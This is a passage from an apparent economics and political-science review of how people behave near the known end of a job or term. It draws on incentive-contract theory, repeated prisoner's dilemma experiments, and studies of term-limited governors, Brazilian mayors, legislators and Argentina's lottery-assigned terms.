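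Effort can also decline with time in office when there is no term limit. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in Ferejohn's solution, which had voters apply the same standard in every term. Voters do better with standards that grow more lenient over time, because the prospect of easier terms later is a further reward for hard work now. A long-serving politician who achieves less each term might therefore be receiving the reward for earlier work under an implicit bargain with voters. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) describes the theoretical question of how voters can best use re-election to motivate politicians as unresolved for nearly four decades after Ferejohn's model.

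### Stronger pay near the end

As the prospect of future wages provides less incentive, a contract can provide more. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, argue that contracts should take into account the sum of the two incentives, so the link between pay and performance should be strongest for workers close to retirement. In the table above, a manager with ten years left would need only 3 cents of performance pay per dollar of output to bring the total incentive to a dollar. The figure would be 70 cents with one year left and the whole dollar in the final year. Gibbons and Murphy found support for the prediction in how chief executives' pay moves with their companies' stock-market performance.

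One weakness of tying pay to output is that output depends partly on luck, and most people will accept only so much risk in their pay. Fama notes that a manager with many years ahead can even out the luck by saving in good years and borrowing in bad ones. In the last year, a manager has little time left to even out good and bad years, so the contract has to expose managers to the most risk when they are least able to absorb it.

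The other weakness is what Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls the "get what you pay for" problem. People supply more of whatever the contract measures. The manager whose bonus depended on yearly profit was responding to the contract, and tying more pay to yearly profit would have made cancelling the five-year project more attractive. Extra pay near the end of a job can both restore effort and distort investment, unless the measure includes results that arrive after the manager leaves.

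### Bonds and pensions

Another approach is to hold something back and pay it only if no misconduct comes to light. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement Malfeasance And The Compensation Of Enforcers*, worked this out for officials who might take bribes. With *g* and *p* as before (the gain and the chance of discovery) and *B* as the amount held back, an official without scruples stays honest as long as

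*pB* ≥ *g*, or *B* ≥ *g*/*p*.

The departing sales representative could gain $500 with a one-in-five chance of discovery, so the employer would have to hold back at least $2,500. The final bonus of $1,000 was too small. If the chance of discovery were one in a hundred, the amount would be $50,000. (The refundable deposits proposed for the prisoner's dilemma only had to match the gain because the intermediary saw every defection, which makes *p* equal to 1.)

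High pay for officials is expensive, but Becker and Stigler observe that the government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, shows that this arrangement amounts to a bond. The worker posts it on joining, receives interest on it as extra pay each year, and gets it back as a pension on retiring. For the representative, at 5% interest, the bond would be roughly $2,500 and the extra pay $125 a year. An employer who catches the worker cheating dismisses them and keeps the bond.

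Career concerns weaken over time, but this stake is as large on the last day as on the first. The final payment must come after the work has finished, though, because a generous salary in the last year doesn't deter misconduct that the employer discovers only after paying that salary.

The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that employers can discourage shirking by paying workers less than they produce when they are young and more than they produce when they are old. Workers dismissed halfway through lose the better-paid years. This has much the same effect as charging workers to start a job, which few would accept. But the high wage also makes older workers want to stay on after what they produce is no longer worth the effort to them. The employer therefore needs a compulsory retirement age, so this remedy for end-of-term effects requires a known end date.

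The evidence for this account is mixed. *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (1982) cites employers' willingness to buy out older workers as a sign that those workers earn more than they produce. In *A Test of Lazear's Mandatory Retirement Model*, Stern and Todd found that company pensions and mandatory retirement tend to go together, which fits the theory. But their estimates of how men retired contradicted one of the theory's important implications.

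A larger difficulty is that employers monitor their workers, which bonds should in theory make unnecessary. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows that an employer free to demand any bond should spend nothing on monitoring, because a large enough bond would deter crime even if the chance of accidental discovery were tiny. Yet explicit bonds were rare, and about 7% of workers in the American private sector outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, and employees still stole at least $15 billion a year, on the lowest estimate the paper cites.

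They considered several reasons why employers don't use bonds more:

- Workers may not have the cash. This can't be the whole explanation, because employers would then at least take what workers did have.
- The employer may accuse an honest worker in order to keep the bond. Promising forfeited bonds to the Red Cross doesn't solve this, since the employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to demand longer hours or lower pay.
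- American and English courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the damage done. A $50,000 forfeit for a $500 offence would probably fail. American law also makes pensions vest after a certain number of years, so the employer can no longer withhold them.
- Harsh penalties offend people who had no intention of cheating. A demand for a bond signals distrust, and managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion.

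Dickens and colleagues suspect that this last reason matters most in practice. If they are right, a bond could backfire by weakening the scruples that keep most workers honest without one.

Bonds also work less well near the end of a term, because an employer who returns the bond on the last day has almost no chance of catching something done wrong the day before. In the five-year project example, the company would have to keep the bond for years after the manager left, then decide whether a poor result came from a bad decision, bad luck or the successor.

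### Overlapping terms

An organisation can outlive all of its members. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that this can make people with limited terms cooperate more than they would in a one-off encounter.

In a hypothetical office of three people, each person serves three years, with one leaving and one joining every year. Anyone who works hard loses 3 points but gives everyone in the office, including themselves, 2 points. A person who thinks only about the current year would not work hard, because doing so would leave them 1 point worse off.

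Now suppose the office has a custom that the two junior members work and the member in the final year does not. If a junior member ever fails to work, nobody works in any later year. Together, the two workers produce 4 points a year for each member. A junior member is left with 1 point after subtracting 3 for effort, and the senior member keeps all 4, so a full term is worth 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 points. A newcomer who does not work in the first year gets 2 points from the other junior member's work and nothing afterward. A member who stops working in the second year gains 1 point that year but loses the 4 points due in the third. The junior members therefore work, even though all three members know when they will leave.

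The custom lets members slack in their last year as a reward for their work in earlier years. It works like Lazear's rising wage, except that the reward comes from colleagues. Cremer similarly found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved much more generally that members can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement if their terms and periods of overlap are long enough.

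Political parties might do something similar for lame ducks. Alesina and Spear's *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* models a party as a succession of candidates, each with a limited horizon. An outgoing politician may want something different from what the party needs for its next candidates. Alesina and Spear suggest transfers between generations within the party, which could give the outgoing politician a reason to protect the party's future.

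Overlap works only if members know how their predecessors behaved. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) examines the problem that newcomers did not see what happened before they arrived. A newcomer who can't tell whether last year's juniors worked doesn't know whether the custom still holds, and the people best placed to explain may have reasons to lie. Staggered terms also do nothing about the final year, when members in the example are idle by design. Finally, the organisation must have no known end date. If everyone knows that the office will close at the end of year 20, the juniors of that year will coast because nobody will be there in year 21 to reward them. The juniors of year 19 can foresee this, so they will coast too, and the same reasoning undoes the custom all the way back to the first year.

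## Laboratory experiments with people in games that end on a known round

People playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory rarely defect from the first round onward, although backward induction implies that two self-interested players who know which round is the last should do so. When Dresher and Flood ran the first experiment on the game in 1950, their two players were economists, and even they cooperated some of the time. Later experiments fairly regularly found that many players cooperate at the start and most of them stop in the last round or two.

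Laboratory experiments suit this question because the experimenter can change when the game ends, what each choice pays or what the players know, while holding the other two fixed. Nobody can do this with a real job or term of office.

### Learning to defect earlier

Economists long disagreed about whether people who play many games with a known end learn to defect earlier and earlier, as unravelling would require. Two well-known experiments, both using ten-round games with a new partner for each game, gave opposite answers. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel recount in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) that in Selten and Stoecker's experiment, the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5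 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set out to explain the disagreement. They re-analysed the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants and games of two to ten rounds, and then ran their own. Undergraduates at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a new random partner. Some played four-round games and others eight-round games, and all knew the length in advance.

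Each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 points and the partner 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version. The table shows the share of players who cooperated.

| Version | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
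| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

Cooperation in the last round nearly disappeared in every version. In the eight-round games, however, students became more likely to cooperate at the start.

Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a round they have picked in advance, as long as the partner does too, and then defect for good. In the new experiment, the share of play that fitted this description rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. This shift removes stray early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But players also move their thresholds earlier, because the best reply to a partner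 who will defect from round 8 is to defect from round 7. Andreoni and Miller's average moved later because the drop in stray defections had a larger effect than the earlier thresholds.

In the easy eight-round games where cooperation survived the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved earlier by only about one round every ten games. Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning rule for each student and used the rules to simulate 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation was still declining at the end of the simulation, but first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for far longer than any laboratory session. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

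Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't think through so many steps of backward induction. Embrey and colleagues tested a different explanation. They calculated how confident a player must be that the partner will return cooperation for it to be worth cooperating at the start. To keep the calculation simple, they considered only two kinds of player, one who cooperates until the partner defects and one who always defects.

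Over the ten weeks, a sales representative who starts by cooperating earns 30 points instead of 14 if the colleague is cooperative, and 9 instead of 10 if the colleague always defects. The possible gain is 16 points and the possible loss is 1, so starting cooperatively earns more on average if the chance that the colleague is cooperative is above 1 in 17 (about 6%). A longer game raises the possible gain but not the possible loss, because a player who meets a defector loses that point only once.

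In the experiment, the break-even chance was 19% for the easy eight-round game and 100% for the difficult four-round game. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that it would be about 41% for both the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game. First-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40% and 60% in both of these games, with no significant difference overall, although students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game if the number of steps mattered in its own right. Payoffs also affected how quickly cooperation unravelled. When Embrey and colleagues simulated the students from the easy eight-round games playing with the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

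In another experiment, Kagel and McGee had teams of two discuss each choice before making it. Teams defected earlier than individuals, and their recorded discussions show them trying to defect one round before their opponents without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. People seem to work through backward induction about one step at a time, as opponents defect earlier than they expected, instead of reasoning all the way back before they start playing.

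### A minority who keep cooperating

Embrey and colleagues had to simulate long-run behavior because their sessions lasted about an hour and a half. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) brought the same people back for 20 consecutive weekdays. They recruited 113 people aged 18 to 61 in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and 94 completed the experiment. The players met online for up to 400 ten-round games, each against a randomly chosen anonymous partner. They earned 5 points each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 7 and the partner 1.

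For the first week, cooperation unravelled much as it had in the shorter experiments. Players cooperated less and less in rounds 9 and 10. From day 7, though, Mao and colleagues could no longer detect any change from one day to the next in when players first defected. The overall rate of cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the experiment. It didn't collapse on day 20 either, although the players knew how long the experiment would last. (Partners were anonymous and changed after every game, so players had little more to lose on day 19 than on day 20.)

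Mao and colleagues traced this stability to 36 of the 94 players, who rarely defected first even in round 10. These "resilient cooperators" earned less than the other players on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately resisted the temptation to defect first, including 33 of the 36 resilient cooperators. Some cared how their partners did, some wanted to be fair or felt guilty about defecting, some thought that cooperation paid in the long run, and others gave no reason.

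The remaining 58 players gradually moved their first defection earlier, but they stopped well short of round 1. The payoffs show why. Suppose 40% of players are resilient and everyone else defects from round 7. A self-interested player who defects from round 6 earns 44 points with any partner. Waiting until round 10 earns 52 points with a resilient partner and 40 with anyone else, for an average of 44.8. Waiting is slightly better, so nobody has a reason to move to round 6. Without resilient cooperators, waiting would earn only 40, and players would do better to keep moving earlier.

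Real players don't all start defecting in the same round, and they don't always choose the best reply. In the experiment, the self-interested majority first defected in about round 8 on average. Mao and colleagues built a simulation in which 40% of players were resilient and the rest learned from experience, and cooperation in the closing rounds stayed stable for at least 4,000 games. When they reduced the share of resilient players below about 10%, cooperation unravelled back to round 1. A rough calculation gives the same threshold. If the other non-resilient players always defected, cooperating until the last round would benefit a player only if more than 10% of players were resilient.

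This is the mechanism that Kreps and colleagues described, except that the committed cooperators really exist and the others learn roughly how many there are. However, Embrey and colleagues found that removing the most cooperative students from their simulations made only a limited difference to how fast cooperation unravelled. The two results may differ partly because Mao and colleagues used longer games with payoffs that favoured cooperation more. Their players could also have guessed that they were meeting the same few dozen people every day, which would have given even selfish players some reason not to spoil the group's habits. Unravelling can evidently stop, but we can't tell how often from one group of 94 people.

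The experiment also gives a reason to distrust short experiments. More than 40% of the players looked like resilient cooperators at first, but some of them gave up after several days of partners defecting on them. A single session would therefore have overestimated the number of resilient cooperators.

### Cooperating for the sake of reputation

A player who cooperates in round 3 may have scruples or may only want the partner to keep cooperating. Defection in the last round is also ambiguous, because the player may have cooperated earlier for selfish reasons, or may be willing to cooperate but expect the partner to defect.

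Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, used a game to tell the two kinds of cooperation apart. In each round, one player moved first and the other responded. After each round there was a 60% chance of another. Before learning whether a round was the last, each player submitted one choice in case it was and another in case it wasn't. The second mover submitted four choices, two for a partner who had cooperated and two for a partner who had defected. The computer then revealed whether the round was the last.

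The second mover's answers are the useful ones because they include a case where cooperation can't be strategic. If the partner has already cooperated and no rounds remain, the second mover can't be exploited and has no later round in which to benefit from cooperating.

There were 30 second movers in the main version of the experiment, and their answers divided as follows:

- 44% defected in every case.
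- 33% returned cooperation if the game was going to continue but defected in the last round.
- 6% returned cooperation in the last round as well.
- 5% cooperated whatever the partner did, last round or not.
- 13% gave some other combination of answers.

So about three times as many second movers cooperated only for reputation as followed either of the two consistent patterns that included cooperation in the last round. If the less consistent answers are included, 21% of second movers returned cooperation in the last round, compared with 48% when the game was going to continue. In the earlier formula's terms, the largest group of cooperators were responding to *L*, what they stood to lose later. A second mover who defected on a cooperative partner in the last round gained 11 points, or €1.65, and for most second movers *m*, their reluctance to defect, was worth less than that.

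Reuben and Suetens also used this design to break down the drop in cooperation at the end, which was 33 percentage points for the pairs as they actually played. They attribute 19 of those points to first movers who stopped cooperating because they expected the second mover to defect, 14 to second movers who had been cooperating for reputation, and less than 1 to second movers who were responding to a first mover's defection. More than half the drop therefore came from first movers who anticipated defection, and their expectations were mostly right.

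Asking for answers in advance might have changed how people behaved, so Reuben and Suetens ran two more versions in which players knew, before they chose, whether the round was the last. The results were similar. The numbers are small, though. Each person played one game, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and 6% of 30 people is about two people.

The share of people who will cooperate in a last round varies between experiments. It was about 40% among Mao's players and perhaps half that among the second movers in this experiment. Only 3% or 4% of the students in Embrey's experiment cooperated in the last round once they had some practice, although others may have been willing to cooperate with a partner they could trust.

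There is other evidence that beliefs about the partner matter. In one version of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, players who had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat cooperated more than players who were almost certain to face a person. This fits the reputation model well. Cox and colleagues later found a result that is harder to explain with the model. Cooperation rose when they let first movers see how the second mover had behaved in an earlier game, even though this should have removed much of the doubt on which the model depends.

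### Hidden and random endings

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people cooperate more when they don't know which round will be the last. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared games with a known end, an unknown end and a random end, and found no significant difference in cooperation rates. Dal Bó, whose experiment Embrey and colleagues included in their review, compared fixed-length games with randomly ending games of the same expected length, and found much higher first-round cooperation when the ending was random.

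In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) let players choose whether to learn how long a game would last. The 384 participants, students in the German city of Jena, knew that it would last between 7 and 17 rounds, and each could ask for the exact number before it began. Choosing not to know might suggest good intentions to the partner, because it meant giving up the chance to plan a last-round defection. On average, 22% of players chose not to know.

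When both players knew the length, cooperation fell from 38% in the second-to-last round to 14% in the last. When neither knew, it fell only from 33% to 30%. When only one player knew, that player took advantage of the other in the last round. By Kavka's argument, the upper limit of 17 rounds should have undone cooperation in all of these pairs, but it did not.

Pairs in which neither player knew the game's length cooperated more in the first round than pairs in which both knew, but less after round 4. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that players became anxious about being caught out, because any round could be the last once the minimum length had passed. The difference in the middle of the game was not statistically significant, and the two groups earned about the same over the whole game.

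These results are also hard to interpret because the players weren't assigned to their groups at random. People who would rather not know the game's length may be more trusting, which would explain their good start. Bruttel and colleagues also couldn't separate players who chose not to know from those who had no choice, because there were very few pairs in which neither player knew the length.

A random ending should be simpler for players, since a constant continuation probability gives them no reason to switch mid-game. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested whether people see this. Their participants played against a computer that cooperated until the player first defected, then defected for the rest of the game. The participants knew this, so they didn't have to guess what the computer would do or worry about being fair to it. They also knew the continuation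 probability, which varied from game to game. With the payoffs in the experiment, the best plan was to cooperate throughout if the probability was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below.

In two groups of students and one group of online workers, only 1% to 3% of people in each made the best choice every time. Many instead cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they thought the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing". The share of people who did it at least once was 78% in the first student group, 75% in the second, and 69% among the online workers.

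One student's results show why defecting is tempting and how it can lower a player's score. In a game with an 85% chance of continuing after each round, the student cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, which happened to be the last. The student earned 495 points, compared with 450 for steady cooperation. In a later game with the same odds, the student again defected in the sixth round, but the game lasted 15 rounds. The student earned 765 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 1,125.

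Duffy and colleagues compare end-timing to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event becomes more likely because it hasn't happened for a while. Some cases were probably careless play, since more than half the participants in each group also cooperated at least once after defecting, which was pointless against this computer. But carelessness doesn't explain all of it, because end-timing became more common with practice in the first two groups, rising from 10% to 14% of the students' games and from 8% to 12% of the online workers' games. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also tended to cooperate less as a game went on.

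These players didn't know when the game would end, but they behaved as if they did. Replacing a fixed end date with a random one won't fully prevent end-of-term effects in people, because some will make up a date and act on it.

### Small stakes and no employer

The players had little money at stake. If a player's partner was still cooperating, defecting in the last round earned the player about one cent more in the experiment by Mao and colleagues, and 4 to 11 cents more in most of Embrey's sessions. Someone who passes up a cent may be decent or may not care about a cent, and we could learn little from either about the sales representative who could take $500 when leaving. Larger sums could also encourage cooperation by giving players more to lose from an early breakdown.

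Most of the participants were students. Duffy and colleagues found that online workers, who were older on average, made more mistakes but engaged in end-timing about as often, which suggests student samples may not distort this result much. But neither group resembles people an organisation has selected and promoted for reliability.

The players also had far more practice at endings than most people get in life. Mao's players each went through about 375 endings, whereas most people leave only a handful of jobs. Behaviour in the first game may therefore be a better guide to behaviour outside the lab. In the three earlier experiments with ten-round games that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, 14% to 22% of players cooperated in the last round of their first game. In the two experiments where people went on to play 20 games, this share fell to 7% in one and zero in the other.

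In almost every experiment, the partners had the same choices, payoffs and power to punish. Bruttel and colleagues gave one player somewhat higher payoffs, and Reuben and Suetens had one player move first, but no player had authority over another. Nobody assigned work, inspected it or withheld pay until the results were in. Of the five behaviours that the departing sales representative might show, these games can measure only breaking faith with a partner. The players have no work to do, so the games can't show whether someone would work less or stay late to prepare a handover.

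Cooperation between two players isn't necessarily good for an employer. Sales representatives who cover up each other's mistakes until their last day are cooperating too. And a player who defects in these games breaks no rule. In the experiment by Reuben and Suetens, people chose between A and B, and the instructions never mentioned cooperation or defection. A person who would feel bad about cheating a colleague might feel nothing about choosing B.

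## Politicians who cannot run again

Unlike the players in the laboratory games, elected politicians have an employer, and many know years ahead which term will be their last because the law sets a limit. In the United States, Fowler's *Term Limits* (2024), a guide to the research, lists limits on the president, the governors of 36 states and the legislators of 15. In the simple electoral model described earlier, a governor in the last permitted term makes no effort.

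Governors in their last term differ from governors in their first in more than whether they can run again, so the obvious test, comparing the two groups, can mislead. A last-term governor has usually had four years of practice and has won an election that weaker governors tend to lose. Last-term governors should therefore be better at the job on average, which could hide a real fall in effort.

Suppose able governors score 80 when they try and 70 when they don't, and weak governors score 50 either way. If half of newcomers are able, and the able ones try, first-term governors average 65. If voters then re-elect only the able ones, who stop trying in their last term, second-term governors average 70. Comparing the two averages would make a last term seem to improve performance, even though every re-elected governor's score fell by 10 points.

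Political scientists separate an accountability effect, which comes from being able to run again, from a competence effect, which comes from experience and from having survived an election. In *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) compared governors' job-approval ratings in states with a two-term limit. They found no significant difference between all first-term and all second-term governors. But among governors who won a second term, approval was more than 5 points higher in the first term on monthly or yearly data. Averaged over whole terms, the gap was about 2 points and not significant. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the accountability effect, because governors who were lucky in their first term are more likely to win, and their ratings would probably have slipped anyway.

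### Governors of American states

Besley and Case (1995) began this line of research with *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, a study of American governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending rose under Democratic governors who could not run again. States with term limits therefore went through a fiscal cycle, and their residents' incomes were lower in the terms when the limit applied.

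The party difference suggests that governors were acting on their own preferences once voters could no longer punish them. If they had simply stopped working, there would be no obvious reason for Democrats to raise taxes and Republicans not to. Acting on their preferences was not necessarily bad conduct, since, as Fowler points out, people disagree about whether higher taxes and spending are good.

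When Besley and Case repeated the analysis in 2003 with data running into the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared. They suspected that some variable they had left out was responsible.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) proposed that the missing variable was competence. More than half of the term-limited governors in the original sample could serve only one term. Fourteen states changed their laws between 1965 and 1992 to allow two. Lame ducks in the early data were therefore mostly in their first term, whereas later ones had mostly won re-election.

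The change in the laws also made it possible to measure the two effects separately. A first-term governor who can run again and a first-term governor who cannot have won the same number of elections, so any difference between them should come from accountability. A first-term lame duck and a second-term lame duck have the same lack of incentive, so any difference between them should come from competence. Alt and colleagues made both comparisons within the 14 states over the years 1950 to 2000, allowing for each state's own trend and for economic and political conditions. (The borrowing figures start in 1973.)

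| Compared with a first-term governor who cannot run again | First-term governor who can run again (accountability) | Second-term governor who cannot run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Cost of state borrowing | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
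| Annual economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

The growth figure for accountability is large, about a quarter of the average growth rate in these states. The two columns are also nearly equal, which would explain why the effect vanished. After a state adopts a two-term limit, its lame ducks belong in the right-hand column and its other governors in the middle one. Comparing the two groups gives a difference close to zero, even though each lame duck still does worse than they would if they faced another election.

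Some states, though, probably moved to two terms because they had a governor worth keeping, which would make the governors who could run again look better than they should. Alt and colleagues checked this by dropping the governors in office when the law changed, and most of the estimates grew. The difference in borrowing costs more than doubled, to 0.14 percentage points.

Their second test, on states that had either a two-term limit or no limit throughout, gave weaker results. Taxes were about 3% higher under second-term governors who couldn't run again than under those who could, and borrowing costs were 0.12 percentage points higher. The differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for an effect on growth therefore comes from the 14 states that changed their laws, a disproportionate number of which are in the South.

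### Corruption among Brazilian mayors

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used auditors' reports on local governments in Brazil to measure misconduct, a more direct sign of how politicians behave than taxes or growth. Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row, and those who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not. The gap was larger when Ferraz and Finan counted only the first-term mayors who later won a second term, so the re-election of more corrupt mayors is unlikely to explain it.

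The gap was also wider where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption, according to Ferraz and Finan's 2010 draft. This fits the earlier formula, in which *L* is everything the agent stands to lose. A mayor can still be imprisoned after leaving office, so where courts are effective, most of *L* remains in the last term and losing the chance of re-election makes less difference.

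Ferraz and Finan reported in an early draft that second-term mayors, though more corrupt, also provided more public goods. So they had not stopped working, or at least their experience more than made up for any loss of effort. Last-term mayors would therefore look much worse if judged only by the audits than if judged only by public services.

Brazilian parties seem unable to restrain outgoing mayors in the way Alesina and Spear suggested. Klasnja and Titiunik (2017) studied all the country's mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012, comparing parties that barely won with parties that barely lost. Winning the mayor's office led to large losses for the party in later elections. They attribute this to term limits combined with politicians' weak attachment to their parties. A mayor who can't run again and feels little loyalty to the party has no reason to protect its name.

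### Legislators in their final term

Following the same person from one term to the next removes differences in talent between people. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, did this for about 6,200 legislators in 14 American states with limits of three terms or more. They collected about 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes. They measured how each legislator's behavior changed between earlier terms and the last permitted one, then compared that with the change among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run.

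In their last term, legislators sponsored about 6% fewer bills and took part in about 88% of votes, compared with an average of 90.5%. Their committee work fell by about 8% of the average. Fouirnaies and Hall combined the three measures into one index, which fell by 0.23 standard deviations. These declines are modest, and most legislators in their last term still did nearly all of what they had done before.

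An alternative explanation is that legislators improve quickly at first and then level off. Legislators in their last term would then seem to fall behind less experienced colleagues, who are still improving, without putting in any less effort. Fouirnaies and Hall tried several other comparison groups and allowed for diminishing returns to experience, and the results barely changed.

Some states' term limits ban legislators for life, while others only require them to sit out a term before running again. The fall in sponsored bills came mainly in the states with lifetime bans. In the other states, some legislators reached the limit more than once. They sponsored about a quarter fewer bills in the term after which they never ran again than in earlier terms that ended in a forced break. This estimate is imprecise and depends on what the legislators later chose to do, but it suggests that the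 end of a term matters much less to people who expect to come back.

Fouirnaies and Hall found no sign that legislators changed their political positions in their last term. Earlier studies of the US Congress disagreed on this. Alt and colleagues cite two that found retiring members voting less often but no significant change in how they voted, and three that found members voting more in line with their own views. Besley and Case's Democratic governors may have behaved differently because a governor has the power to act on a preference for higher spending, whereas one legislator's vote rarely decides anything.

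Some of the drop in committee work may not have been the legislators' choice. They were less likely to chair a committee in their last term, and a party leader might well prefer to give the post to someone who will still be there in two years. Fowler raises the general point that officials and colleagues have less reason to cooperate with a politician who is about to leave. A known end date also changes how others treat the agent, and productivity figures can't separate that effect from changes in the agent's own behaviour.

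Sponsoring fewer bills is also ambiguous, as the departing sales representative's call log was. A legislator might be coasting, or might see little point in starting a bill that would need a sponsor in the next session.

### Terms of different lengths, assigned by lottery

In all of these studies, the politicians with short horizons came to have them in a different way from the others, so the two groups may have differed in other respects. Assigning term lengths by lottery avoids this problem, and Argentina did so in January 1984, just after its return to democracy. Voters had elected all 254 members of the lower house at once, but the constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so half the members had to serve two years instead of the usual four. Officials divided the members into two groups balanced by province and party, then drew one of two lettered balls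 from a drum to decide which group would get four years.

Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, compared the two groups over the next two years, while both served in the same chamber. In the weeks the house had worked before the draw, the groups had attended, spoken and introduced bills at similar rates.

Two simple arguments predicted that the members with two-year terms would work harder. They would face the voters sooner, so the electoral reward for good work was closer. Members with four years could also afford to spread their effort over a longer period. The opposite happened. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised studies, gives these results for the lower house:

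- Members with two-year terms attended 79.8% of floor sessions, and those with four-year terms attended 2.5 percentage points more.
- Committee attendance was 50.8% for the two-year group and 6.3 points higher for the four-year group.
- Members with four-year terms got nearly twice as many of their own bills passed, although the difference was less than one bill each.

On an index of all the measures, the four-year group was ahead by 0.21 standard deviations. A second lottery, in 2001, gave Argentina's senators terms of two, four or six years, and those with the longer terms were ahead by 0.46 standard deviations. (There were only 71 senators in the study, so the larger figure is less certain.)

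Campaigning for the upcoming election does not appear to explain why members with short terms worked less. In the lower house, the gap was no wider in the second year, when the short-term members were campaigning, than in the first. It was also no wider for members from distant provinces, who had to leave Buenos Aires to campaign. In the Senate, members with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms during the first two years, when neither group faced an election.

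In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Dal Bó and Rossi explain the result by what they call an investment payback logic. Much of a legislator's work, such as learning procedure or developing a bill, pays off over several years, and a member with only two years guaranteed may not be there to benefit. The manager who turned down a five-year project with two years left in the job made the same calculation. If this is right, term length should matter less to members in safe seats, who can expect to stay whichever term the lottery gives them, and J-PAL reports that it did.

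This is the cleanest evidence that a shorter horizon by itself reduces effort, but it differs from a term limit because all of these legislators could run again. The lottery shortened their guaranteed time in office, but voters could still reward or punish them, so it can't show how people behave once voters lose that power. The timing also differs, since members with short terms worked less from the first year and showed no sign of a slump as the end approached.

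Similar lotteries in the United States gave similar results. After each redrawing of district boundaries, the senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas randomly give some members two-year terms and others four-year terms. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found that senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills than those with four-year terms. They also raised and spent more on campaigns, but were no more responsive to their constituents, even though they would face voters sooner. The results differed somewhat between the states.

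Titiunik warns against using these lotteries to decide how long terms should be. They show how one member responds when colleagues have terms of a different length. If a legislature lengthened everyone's term, members might deal with each other differently, and the overall effect could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the lotteries.

### The case for a limit

So far, politicians who can run again have done better on almost every measure except taxation. Yet term limits are popular with voters, and there is a serious argument for them. A politician who wants to keep the job will do what wins elections, which isn't always what serves the voters. Fowler gives the example of spending on airport security, which everyone can see, instead of on intelligence work, which might prevent more attacks.

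Recent evidence suggests that an approaching election can change how much governors spend. *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) uses American states' moves from two-year to four-year terms for governors, which took place at different times between 1937 and 2008. The longer terms reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. The reduction came mainly in states where the governor expected a close race at the next election, as would happen if some of the earlier spending had been meant to win votes.

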